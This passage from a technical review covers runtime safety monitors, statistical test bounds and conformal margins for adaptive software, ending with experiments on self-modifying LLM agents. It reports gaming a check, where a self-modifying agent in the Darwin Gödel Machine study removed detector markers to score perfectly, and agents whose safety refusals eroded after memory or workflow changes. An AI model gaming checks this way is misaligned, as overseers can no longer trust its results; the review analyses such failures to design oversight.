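- **A protected monitor.** The adaptive software cannot change the monitor, the fallback controller or the data they use.

Even a correct monitor and fallback controller may not run on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the monitor or the fallback controller, the guarantee no longer holds.

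A thorough monitor may also be too slow. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018) gives an example in which the light turns red while the monitor is still calculating whether a car can cross an intersection within two seconds.

A state that is safe for one hazard may be unsafe for another. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If each hazard has its own monitor and fallback, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary while doing so. Verifying each fallback separately doesn't show that the aircraft can respect both limits at once.

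Protecting the monitor means protecting its inputs too. Suppose the monitor reads the braking figure from knowledge it shares with the managing system, and the managing system wrongly raises it from 5 to 7 m/s². The monitor then waits until the car is about 39 m from the obstacle before intervening. Even on a dry road, the car hits the obstacle at almost 11 m/s. A safer design would let the managing system lower the verified figure but never raise it. The car could then adapt to rain, and an error by the managing system could only make the monitor intervene earlier than the verified figure requires.

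### The cost of caution

Engineers can allow for uncertainty by requiring safety across a range of conditions. If the brakes could slow the car at anywhere from 3 to 5 m/s², the fallback takes over 77 m from the obstacle, and the guarantee covers wet and dry roads. On a dry road, the car then stops 27 m before the obstacle.

This caution limits what the adaptive controller can do. If the sensors detect obstacles reliably only up to 50 m away, a monitor that always assumes a wet road must keep the car below about 16 m/s, even on a dry road where a learned controller could safely drive at 20 m/s.

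Unnecessary interventions can also leave a system unprotected, because its operators may turn the safeguard off. Hobbs and colleagues discuss a system that pulls fighter jets up before they hit the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and began recovering when they felt they had to. The developers decided from the results that an automatic recovery should start with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, so that it would not interfere with an alert pilot. One pilot said that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

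### Why the method suits safety properties

The safety proof does not guarantee that the car will reach its destination, which is a liveness property. A fallback controller that keeps the car parked, for example, prevents every collision the car could cause by driving. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture* includes a separate theorem that the adaptive controller keeps control if all its commands are recoverable and the look-ahead fallback controller and the monitor are both optimal. Even under those conditions, the adaptive controller might drive in circles and never reach the destination.

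Enforcing a deadline is harder than detecting that the system has missed it. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of a car that must turn within ten seconds of signalling left. Blocking dangerous actions won't make the car turn, and oncoming traffic may leave no safe way to turn in time. To guarantee the deadline, engineers would need a fallback that can always complete the turn.

Quality properties such as average speed and energy use also depend on the adaptive controller, even when the monitor can keep the car within safety limits. Mallozzi and colleagues propose penalising the learning agent whenever the monitor blocks an action, so that the agent learns to need fewer interventions. This could improve performance, but their paper reports no experiments.

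### Machine-learning outputs in a safety monitor

Bansal and colleagues try to make a cautious monitor less disruptive while keeping its guarantee. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design for cars whose machine-learning software may fail to detect an obstacle. In that design, a separate, conventional algorithm analyses data from LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and algorithm.

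If k were 0.01 and b were 0.2 m, for instance, the algorithm would detect every obstacle at least 0.7 m high at 50 m. That would support the dry-road guarantee for those obstacles. At the 77 m needed on a wet road, the minimum height would be almost a metre.

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may make an emergency stop for an obstacle that is not in the car's path. Synergistic Simplex gives the safety monitor the lane positions detected by the machine-learning software. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores obstacles farther away.

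Safety standards normally prohibit a monitor from using unverified outputs like these. Bansal and colleagues allow them only if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. They prove that if obstacle detection fails but lane detection is correct, the monitor prevents the failure from causing unsafe behaviour. They don't let the monitor use information from earlier processing steps that feed the obstacle detector, because one fault there could affect both.

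The guarantee doesn't cover cases in which both functions fail. Let f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> be the probabilities that faults in lane detection and obstacle detection, respectively, cause unsafe behaviour by the car. Let f<sub>3</sub> be the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. If both functions fail, the probability of unsafe behaviour is

- f<sub>1</sub> with Perception Simplex
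- f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>f<sub>3</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub>f<sub>3</sub> with Synergistic Simplex
- f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>f<sub>2</sub> with no monitor.

With illustrative values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, these probabilities are 0.20, 0.36 and 0.60. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal, but its size depends on f<sub>3</sub>. If lane faults always misled the monitor, it would provide no protection in this case.

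A misplaced lane line could make the new monitor treat an obstacle ahead as being in the next lane, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. This makes it hard to accept their further argument that the design adds no new failure modes, since a car needs correct lane detection anyway. In their test system, both outputs also come from one driving model that uses the same camera and LiDAR data, so an unusual scene could make both fail at once.

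The main experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator. The researchers recorded the driving model's actions on a clear road and replayed them with an obstacle present, as if the model had missed it. They ran each combination of system and obstacle position ten times:

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time for completed routes, obstacle in next lane |
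|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 runs | 0 | 10 | 10.53 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 0 | 1 | 15.30 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 0 | 7 | 15.14 s |

No system hit the obstacle in the next lane, so lane information removed many unnecessary stops. The two monitored systems had similar times, but the comparison is unreliable because Perception Simplex finished only once.

When the monitor in Synergistic Simplex rejects an action, it can also send the driving software the limits that the action would break, so that the software can propose another. If the new action fails the check too, the car brakes. The driving model in CARLA could not accept such limits, so the researchers tested this part in the nuPlan simulator instead. With an undetected obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%) by changing lanes early enough.

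The researchers never tested the two links together in one system. The CARLA tests took place in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. The guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It doesn't cover oncoming vehicles, because the distance needed to avoid a collision then depends on what the other driver does.

### Networks with many controllers

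Other controllers can also push a system out of its recoverable set. The car has enough room to stop when it is 60 m from an obstacle on a dry road, but not if another car cuts in 30 m ahead and stops abruptly. The first car's monitor has made no mistake in this case.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) reviews mobile phone networks in which separate AI controllers manage radio capacity, energy use and service quality. It finds no general mechanism that checks whether the controllers' decisions remain compatible as conditions change. Existing safeguards in open radio networks mostly follow fixed rules. Some reverse a setting only after performance has dropped, which can limit the damage but cannot guarantee that service never falls below the required level.

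Two actions that are safe separately may be unsafe together. Suppose three radio carriers, each with a capacity of 100 Mbit/s, serve a demand of 150 Mbit/s. Switching off any one leaves 200 Mbit/s, which is enough. If two controllers each get approval to switch off a different carrier, only 100 Mbit/s remains.

An approval can also become outdated before the system acts on it. Belter and Głąbowski propose a run-time layer that records the assumptions behind each decision and checks them again before the action goes ahead. In their example, an energy controller decides to turn off a carrier while traffic is low, but another controller predicts a rise in demand before the first one acts. The layer would then reduce the carrier's power instead of turning it off. If the carrier were already off, the layer would turn it back on, but some network changes are harder to reverse.

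Belter and Głąbowski have not yet tested this layer, and it lacks two things the Simplex proof needs. The assumptions behind a neural network's decision may be incomplete, so the layer could approve an action without checking a condition that matters. The whole network also has no verified fallback. If time runs out during a conflict, the layer rejects the lower-priority action and lets the other proceed, but the higher-priority action may be unsafe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* gives each agent its own monitor and fallback, but Belter and Głąbowski find that such methods don't yet cover network controllers with different goals and timescales.

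Some radio control loops run every 10 milliseconds to one second, and checks must fit in the time left after making and carrying out a decision. If those steps take 9 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond cycle, one millisecond remains. Checking all 190 pairs of 20 controllers in that time would allow about five microseconds per pair. Belter and Głąbowski suggest running quick checks only on controllers that share resources and doing the deeper analysis in the background. That analysis may finish too late to prevent harm from an action, so prevention depends on the quick checks.

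## Statistical guarantees from testing

A verified monitor can prevent violations of a safety property, but it doesn't show how often the adaptive software will respond late or fail at its task. Engineers can estimate this by running the system many times under random conditions and counting the failures. Statistical model checking runs a model of the system, while testing runs the software itself, including any behaviour a model would leave out. If few runs fail, engineers can use the test results to put an upper bound on the probability of failure, at a stated confidence, for conditions like those tested.

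### The zero-failure rule

Suppose each run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p is 0.001 or more, this chance is at most 0.999<sup>n</sup>. To keep it at or below 5%, engineers need

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

If a system completes 2,995 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The number of runs needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate limit, so a limit of one in a million takes about three million runs. A team that wants to allow one failure needs about 4,740 runs for the 1-in-1,000 limit, and must decide to allow it before testing starts.

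The 95% describes the test procedure. A system that fails once in 1,000 runs would pass about one in twenty such tests. If a team submitted 100 versions that all failed at that rate, about five would pass, and all five would be over the limit.

### Why the bound expires

If the online shop's managing system starts every test run in its launch state and adapts to a simulated surge, the bound covers those adaptations. But in operation, the system keeps what it has learned. Mandrioli and Maggio (2020) point out in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* that adaptive software may behave differently in identical conditions, depending on its past behaviour and accumulated knowledge. After a month, the shop is in a state that none of the 2,995 runs started from. If it has also replaced its checkout component, p is now the failure probability of a different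 program. The old runs support a bound on the new p only if engineers can show separately that the change doesn't make failures more likely.

A change in the surroundings has the same effect. Suppose 1% of the test runs contained a surge, and the shop fails in 5% of surges and never otherwise. Then p is 0.0005, which is within the limit. If an advertising campaign makes surges ten times as common, p rises to 0.005 without any change to the software.

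### Testing the adaptation layer

Mandrioli and Maggio recommend randomising everything the system is supposed to adapt to and holding constant whatever will stay constant in operation. Each test produces one performance figure, such as an average response time. They apply scenario theory, a method from control engineering, and use the worst figure from n tests as the bound.

Suppose higher results are worse, and let q be the level that a random run exceeds with probability ε. The worst of n results falls below q only if all n do, which has probability (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>, the chance that a future run is worse than the worst one seen is at most ε. This is the zero-failure formula again, and it holds for any distribution of results.

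In an extended article with the same main title, Mandrioli and Maggio (2021) compared scenario theory with two older methods. Monte Carlo sampling estimates the average result, and extreme value theory fits a curve to the worst results to estimate how likely even worse ones are. The first test system was a simulated tele-assistance service, much like the health-assistance system that Weyns describes. Its managing system favours providers that have recently succeeded. The tests varied the requests and the providers' failures, and measured the average number of attempts per request. The results for 500 tests were:

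| Method | Result | Assumptions about the results |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | average of about 1.45 attempts | finite variance, and enough tests for the average to be roughly normally distributed |
| Extreme value theory | 0.37% to 0.92% chance of more than 1.9 attempts | finite variance, and enough extreme results to fit the curve |
| Scenario theory | at most a 2% chance of more than 2.081 attempts, with 99.996% confidence | none |

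All three methods also assume that the tests are independent and represent real operation. The range for extreme value theory comes from fitting the curve to the 25, 50, 75 or 100 worst results, and the theory doesn't determine how many to use. With 250 tests, scenario theory gives the same bound at 99.36% confidence. The bound applies to the average over a whole test, so a single request may need many more attempts.

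Mandrioli and Maggio slightly overstate their objection that Monte Carlo sampling offers no general way to quantify confidence in the average. If the designers capped attempts at ten, Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% confidence interval for the average after 500 tests, though the interval would be wide, at about ±0.55 attempts.

The second system was a real video encoder that adjusts its compression and filters from frame to frame. Mandrioli and Maggio ran four adaptation strategies on 160 sports videos from a YouTube dataset. For each strategy, they could state with 99.2% confidence that at most 3% of videos would give a worse result than the worst one observed. They also report a 1% bound at 96% confidence, but their formula gives only 80% confidence for that bound with 160 tests.

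A simple controller that changes settings in fixed steps had a worst image quality error of 0.1685, close to the 0.1777 of a reinforcement learning algorithm, but the learning algorithm's average error was less than half as large. Under extreme value theory, either one could rank first, depending on how many results went into the fit. Mandrioli and Maggio prefer the learning algorithm because the step controller produced far larger frames than requested. They add that, at 99.2% confidence, this choice is unlikely to be wrong, but that doesn't follow from a separate upper bound for each strategy. With eight bounds, for four strategies and two measures, the chance that at least one is wrong could also be as high as 6%.

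The same videos show how much the choice of test conditions matters. The learning algorithm's worst average excess in frame size was about 35,000 bytes, but it would have been about 25,000 without the 1080p videos. A team that had tested only lower and higher resolutions might well have assumed that their results covered 1080p too.

The third system steers simulated cars away from crowded streets. Mandrioli and Maggio wanted a 3% bound at 99.99% confidence, which takes 300 tests, so they ran 300 with the adaptation and 300 without it. Each test had 800 to 1,200 cars on random trips. In the worst test with adaptation, trips took on average 3.02 times as long as they would on empty roads, against 3.06 times without it. The bounds hold only for that street map, test length and interval between adaptations. Mandrioli and Maggio conclude that the strategy makes no relevant difference to traffic,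 but similar worst cases can't establish that, because the strategy might shorten typical trips and leave the worst test unchanged.

Designers want an adaptive system to cope with circumstances nobody foresaw, but testers have to define the circumstances they sample from. Recordings from real operation avoid some of the guesswork in doing this, although they represent only the period when they were made.

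### Many changes and one error budget

A system that keeps changing needs a new set of tests for each change, and each set could wrongly accept a harmful one. If the system proposes fifty harmful changes, and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

Under the zero-failure rule, a version that fails exactly once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing. A version that fails twice as often has a 0.25% chance, and the chance of accepting at least one of fifty such versions is about 12%. Versions that fail once in 100 runs almost never pass. The changes over the limit that get through are therefore mostly only slightly over it.

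To control the total, the team can set an error budget of 5% for the system's whole life and give the k-th test a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), so the shares are 2.5%, 0.83%, 0.42% and so on. These never add up to more than 5%, because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, so the chance of ever accepting a harmful change is at most 5%, however many changes the system proposes.

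Smaller shares require more runs. The last column below gives the chance of passing for a good version, one that fails only once in 10,000 runs:

| Proposed change | Share of the budget | Failure-free runs needed | Chance that the good version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 3,688 | 69% |
| 10th | 0.045% | 7,693 | 46% |
| 50th | 0.002% | 10,835 | 34% |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 16,804 | 19% |

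If a run takes one minute on a single machine, the first test takes two and a half days and the fiftieth takes seven and a half. The number of runs grows slowly, but a longer test also gives a good version more opportunities to fail once, so a version ten times better than required has only a one-in-three chance of passing the fiftieth test. The team can allow a few failures, which makes good versions more likely to pass but takes even more runs. If the team knows that there will be at most fifty changes, it can give each a share of 0.1%, which takes 6,905 runs every time.

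Rejected proposals also use up their shares, so a system that proposes changes freely soon needs very long tests. Each test also needs fresh runs. Passing earlier test cases again is much weaker evidence if the system can see those cases and choose its next change to suit them, as an agent that selects its own modifications by benchmark score may do.

### Scenario coevolution

Random tests find rare faults slowly, because most of them repeat easy cases. Scenario coevolution, which is unrelated to scenario theory, searches for difficult cases and updates them as the system improves. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems*, arguing that a fixed set of tests will bias a learning system towards those tests.

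Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues tried the idea on a simulated factory in *Scenario Co-Evolution for Reinforcement Learning on a Grid World Smart Factory Domain* (2019). An agent must find its way around obstacles to produce a set of items. An evolutionary algorithm starts with random obstacle layouts, then keeps and varies those in which the agent does worst. The agent trains on these layouts, and the algorithm then searches for new ones that are hard for the improved agent.

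A follow-up article, *The scenario coevolution paradigm* (Gabor, Sedlmeier and colleagues, 2020), reports that the researchers repeatedly tested the agent on 1,000 random layouts during 10,000 training episodes. It did better than an agent trained only on random layouts, even after they counted the computing time for the search. The comparison was fair because the search hadn't selected the test layouts.

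The evolved layouts are good evidence of particular weaknesses, but they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. If the agent fails in 15 of 20 evolved layouts, it may still succeed in almost every layout it meets in operation. If it fails in none, faults may be rare or the search may be poor at finding them. The zero-failure rule requires layouts drawn at random from operating conditions, but the search is designed to find layouts where the agent fails.

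The 2018 paper's claim that every step of testing must become self-adaptive therefore applies better to finding faults than to the final test. In the 2020 article, Gabor and colleagues themselves advise keeping the data for the final test as separate as possible from the evolving scenarios. They concede that this duplicates a lot of work and that independent data are usually scarce. The search also needs a simulator. The factory simulator can produce every situation the researchers defined, which is rarely possible for a real factory.

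They also recommend a "cool-down", in which the system is allowed to change less after deployment than during development, and less still in operation. If it needed to change drastically, a human supervisor would normally be brought in. The cool-down would also help with the error budget, since fewer changes need fewer tests.

### Conformal methods for shifting data

A running system can also use its own recent errors to put margins around its predictions. Suppose the shop predicts each response time and has recorded how far the actual time exceeded the prediction for 99 requests. If the next request comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 errors. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This method, conformal prediction, works with any predictor, including a neural network.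 It requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

This condition often does not hold in practice. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, note that the guarantees typically fail when the data change after calibration. An adaptive system can cause this change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that update their safety margins, which leads to new control policies that can alter the errors the margins were calculated to cover. The paper proposes comparing the errors before and after the update under the same random conditions. In the simplest case, if an update can raise an error by at most 5 milliseconds, adding 5 milliseconds to the margin preserves the guarantee.

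Other corrections also need some knowledge of the shift. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that if no event's probability changes by more than ρ, the guarantee weakens by at most ρ. With a ρ of 0.01, a 90% guarantee becomes 89%, which may be acceptable, but a failure limit of 0.001 becomes 0.011. A small shift can therefore make a bound on rare failures almost worthless.

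*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) describes a method that gives more weight to past observations that resemble the new conditions. Engineers usually have to estimate these weights, so the method widens its margins to allow for errors in them. One experiment used feedback-driven molecular design, which is closer to an adaptive system than a simple change of data is. Wang and colleagues' method handles an unknown change in the mix of known types of case, for example if more of the shop's requests came from phones. It does not cover types of request that are absent from the calibration data.

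Adaptive conformal inference needs no description of the shift, because it corrects the margin after each prediction. Let a<sub>t</sub> be the miss rate the system uses to choose its margin at step t, and let e<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the result falls outside the margin and 0 otherwise. For a target miss rate of 10%, the update is

a<sub>t+1</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> + γ(0.1 − e<sub>t</sub>)

With γ = 0.02, a miss lowers a<sub>t</sub> by 0.018, which widens the margin, and a success raises it by 0.002. If a<sub>t</sub> falls below zero, the margin becomes unlimited, so the prediction cannot miss. If it rises above one, the system counts every result as a miss. So a<sub>t</sub> always stays between −0.02 and 1.02. If a<sub>t</sub> starts at 0.1, adding up the updates shows that, for any data, the miss rate over T predictions differs from 10% by at most 0.92/(0.02T), which is 4.6 percentage points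 after 1,000 predictions.

*Green SARC* (2026) tests this method as a way to limit the costs of AI agents. The researchers calibrated a margin on short conversations and applied it to long ones. The fixed margin covered 98.8% of cases instead of the intended 90%, so it would have blocked work unnecessarily. Adaptive conformal inference lowered coverage to 90.0%. The component that approves the agents' actions at run time doesn't yet use conformal margins.

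The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so misses can cluster. If a surge begins when a<sub>t</sub> is 0.1, the shop could miss six response times in a row before the margin becomes unlimited, and an unlimited margin doesn't help in planning capacity. The basic update also treats a one-millisecond miss the same as a ten-second one. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) weights each miss by its severity, so the margin widens more after a serious one. The correction still comes after the miss, which may be acceptable for response times but not for charging a customer twice.

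## Experiments with AI that adapts software or modifies itself

Statistical tests treat software as a black box, so engineers can apply them to systems whose decisions nobody can write as equations, such as large language models (neural networks that produce text and code). In some experiments, a language model acts as the managing system of other software. In others, it is part of an agent (a program that carries out tasks with tools) that changes its own code, memory, tools or weights.

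### A language model as the managing system

In *POLARIS*, Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a language model to control SWIM, a simulated web application. Like the online shop, SWIM can add servers, here up to three, and each takes 60 seconds to start. It can also lower a "dimmer", the probability that a page includes optional content.

POLARIS has three layers. The first collects measurements and carries out commands, and the second decides what to do. If the average response time exceeds 0.75 seconds, a fast controller with simple rules adds a server or lowers the dimmer. Otherwise, a language model called the Reasoner looks up past events, predicts the effect of an action with a statistical model, and proposes a response. In the third layer, another language model, the Meta-Learner, reviews the record and rewrites the Reasoner's instructions and thresholds. For example, it might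 lower the threshold for dangerous server use from 90% to 80%, so the Reasoner adds a server earlier.

In POLARIS, the weights of both language models, the fast controller's rules and the hard limits stay fixed. POLARIS can act on the servers or the dimmer only if a verifier accepts the action. Pandey and colleagues say the verifier could be a check against fixed limits, a runtime monitor or a model checker, but they used only the first in their experiments. If that check is correct, POLARIS never runs more than three servers, but the check doesn't guarantee that a permitted action will keep responses fast. The paper describes no test that the Meta-Learner's new instructions must pass before the Reasoner uses them.

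The fast controller resembles a fallback controller, but it comes without a proof that it can bring response times down before they pass the one-second target. In the experiments it often didn't. These are the main results on a record of real web traffic, where total utility is SWIM's overall score:

| Managing system | Late responses | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| POLARIS with GPT-5 | 6.2% | 5,445 |
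| POLARIS with GPT-OSS 20B | 5.4% | 5,406 |
| Cobra | 3.3% | 5,378 |
| PLA | 0.6% | 5,306 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Flash | 6.0% | 5,294 |
| POLARIS with Gemini Pro | 4.9% | 5,093 |
| Thallium | 0.3% | 4,659 |
| SWIM's better set of simple rules | 28.8% | 2,647 |

The best version of POLARIS scored 1.3% more than Cobra, which plans with a mathematical model, but two of the four versions scored less than both Cobra and PLA. Pandey and colleagues took the Cobra and PLA scores from another study, so small differences mean little. They also claim that POLARIS had fewer slow responses than earlier methods, but this is true only in comparison with the simple rules. Thallium, Stevens and Bagheri's planner, had far fewer than POLARIS.

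The Meta-Learner did help on this traffic. When Pandey and colleagues removed it from the Gemini Flash version, late responses rose from 6% to 18%. On a second test system, which switches between object-detection models, POLARIS had a lower median response time than an earlier method (0.096 seconds compared with 0.132), but the detection models' average confidence was also lower (0.688 compared with 0.729).

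### An agent that rewrites its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the original Gödel machine's requirement of a proof with tests on programming tasks. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. It then repeats five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
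2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive.

The language model, the tests and the rules for choosing parents stay fixed, while the harness can change. No person has to approve a change, and a new agent doesn't have to beat its parent. The best agent's ancestry includes two drops in score. Zhang and colleagues allow such drops because a worse version can lead to a better one later, so the method does not guarantee that each accepted change is an improvement.

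After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks from SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark could be smaller by chance, but choosing the top scorer from many agents on 50 tasks also favours lucky ones. Much of the improvement was real, since the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score.

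Later designs let systems change more of themselves. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools at run time.

### A perfect score without a solution

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the same method to try to stop the language model from writing out a test run and its results as plain text without running anything, which it sometimes did when its input was very long. To detect this, they had the harness attach special markers to every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool.

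Each agent received a score from 0 to 2 on three tasks. Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by legitimate means, such as removing imaginary results from the output. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped recording the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The detector found no markers, so it counted no imitations, but the fault remained.

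This kind of cheating was less frequent when the researchers hid the detector's code from the agents, but it still happened because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. The self-driving car's monitor had the same weakness when it took its braking figure from data that the managing system could change.

### Safety before and after self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments measured programming skill. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety in agents that had modified themselves to perform better. They use the term "misevolution" for self-modification that leads to unintended harmful results, and studied four routes to it:

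| What changed | What accepted the change | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, through training on tasks the model generated | The training procedure | Score on collections of harmful requests | Lower score for every model |
| Memory, through notes from three rounds of programming tasks | The agent, which wrote the notes | Refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code | Refused 54.4% |
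| Workflow, the sequence of steps for solving a task | An optimiser, by score on programming tasks | Refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code | Refused 5.6% |
| Tools that the agent wrote and stored | The agent | No measurement | Unsafe in 65.5% of later tasks on average |

The comparison is weakest for tools. Eight language models each wrote a tool for a harmless task and then handled a similar task with a security risk. The test did not measure agents that had stored no tools, so the 65.5% may partly reflect how insecurely these models write code anyway. In another test, six models decided whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had planted malicious code. The most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time, but this test also had no comparison measurement.

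The memory and workflow results are harder to dismiss because the language model stayed the same and only the material around it changed. The new workflow, which made three attempts at each task and picked the best one, also looked harmless. But given a harmful request, it could pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous.

Safety fell gradually over 200 steps of self-training, measured every ten steps. But a simulated customer-service agent was stable for 50 conversations and then changed abruptly. It had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings.

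The remedies Shao and colleagues tried helped only partly. For instance, telling the agent to treat its notes as references raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Such written rules may also weaken over time, since *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) describes plain-text security rules as easy to bypass over long periods of operation.

Later work found similar declines with other agents. In *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), agents that saved reusable skills became more useful in 15 of 21 settings, but they also did more harm on malicious tasks in 17. Harm in later sessions was less common, because it occurs only when an agent reuses an unsafe skill. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a decline over up to 800 steps even when agents learned only from harmless tasks. Giving the agents examples of refusals reduced the harm but made them refuse legitimate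 requests. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attacks succeeded much less often after researchers removed the accumulated memory, which suggests that the memory was responsible.

A property measured before self-modification can therefore be lost afterwards, but none of these experiments measured how often this happens in deployed systems. In the memory experiment, the share of requests that led to harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, but every request in that test asked for harmful code. If one in 10,000 requests to a deployed system asked for it, harmful results would rise from about 0.6 to 21 per million requests. If one in 100 did, they would rise from 60 to 2,060. Deployed agents may also have other safeguards, such as a filter on what they can run.

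### Retesting after each change

People found most of these losses by repeating a test, so an obvious response is to repeat it after every change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends this for software that contains a language model. The team keeps a fixed set of important cases and runs them whenever the model, its instructions or its main documents change. This would have caught the fall in refusals from 36.3% to 5.6% with the new workflow in the misevolution study.

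Retesting also finds harmful changes in practice. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), most of the self-modifications that the tests rejected had improved performance on the current task but made protected behaviour worse. However, each round rechecked at most two protected cases, so some accepted changes may have harmed behaviour that was not rechecked.

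Even rerunning every test detects only the changes that the tests cover. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites an experiment on a small coding agent in which the project's own tests rejected 25.3% of the revisions that changed its behaviour, while test suites built to detect such revisions rejected 59.9%. Some of the missed revisions may have been harmless, but passing either set of tests did not show that behaviour had stayed the same.

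A change can also become unsafe after it passes its tests. Suppose the shop's agent speeds up refunds by remembering which employees may approve them. Every test succeeds, because none of them covers an employee losing that permission. The owners later start withdrawing permissions, and the agent still accepts approvals from employees who have lost theirs. Retesting after each change to the agent would not catch this, because the agent hasn't changed since the last test.

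*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports this kind of failure in controlled experiments. Changes that had passed the full initial test suite became unsafe when a new dependency on authorisation appeared. Outdated scores prolonged the problem because they favoured unsafe versions over correct ones in the archive. Rejecting a new version didn't necessarily help, since the old one stayed in use and could also be unsafe. Safety improved when the researchers tested the deployed version against current requirements, refreshed the scores in the archive and kept a tested fallback. They assumed that the tests were correct.

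Retesting also takes a lot of work when an agent's memory changes with every conversation. Shao and colleagues gave the customer-service agent ten test requests after every ten conversations. Testing after every conversation would take ten test requests per customer. Even if all ten answers were safe, the failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

If a test fails after the change is in use, the team can restore the old version but may not be able to undo what the new one did. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) recommends authorisation and spending limits for this reason. A daily limit on refunds would cap the shop's losses however badly the agent's memory had changed.

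Finally, retesting requires tests that the agent cannot influence, a requirement the markers did not meet. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps all safeguards in parts that the agent cannot modify and recommends that people review new code before using it.

### Accepting changes under a bounded risk

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to limit the chance of ever accepting a bad change. An agent can propose changes freely, but each one must pass a test on fresh data. The tests share a lifetime error budget, so a budget of 5% gives at least a 95% chance that every accepted change improves the chosen score.

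The test works like a series of bets. The bettor starts with one unit and stakes a fixed fraction of the total, say half, on the new version in each task. The total grows by half when the new version succeeds on a task that the old one fails, halves in the opposite case, and otherwise stays the same. If the new version is no better, the total has at most a 2.5% chance of ever reaching 40. An engineer who has allotted this change a 2.5% risk of being wrongly accepted can therefore check after every task and accept it once the total reaches 40, as it would after ten wins in a row.

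The guarantee assumes that the score and the test conditions stay the same, the data are valid, and the agent cannot alter the tests or the record of the budget. An agent that removed the detector's markers would break the last assumption. The guarantee covers only the chosen score, so if that score doesn't measure safety, a change can pass and still make the agent less safe.

Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small numerical program, with 2,000 simulated histories of 40 rounds each. When the program accepted any change that did better on eight quick comparisons, 76.5% of the histories contained at least one change that brought no improvement. With the lifetime error budget, no history contained such a change, but the program needed about nine times as many comparisons. Testing each change at the 5% level without the budget also produced no such errors and took slightly fewer comparisons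 than using the budget.

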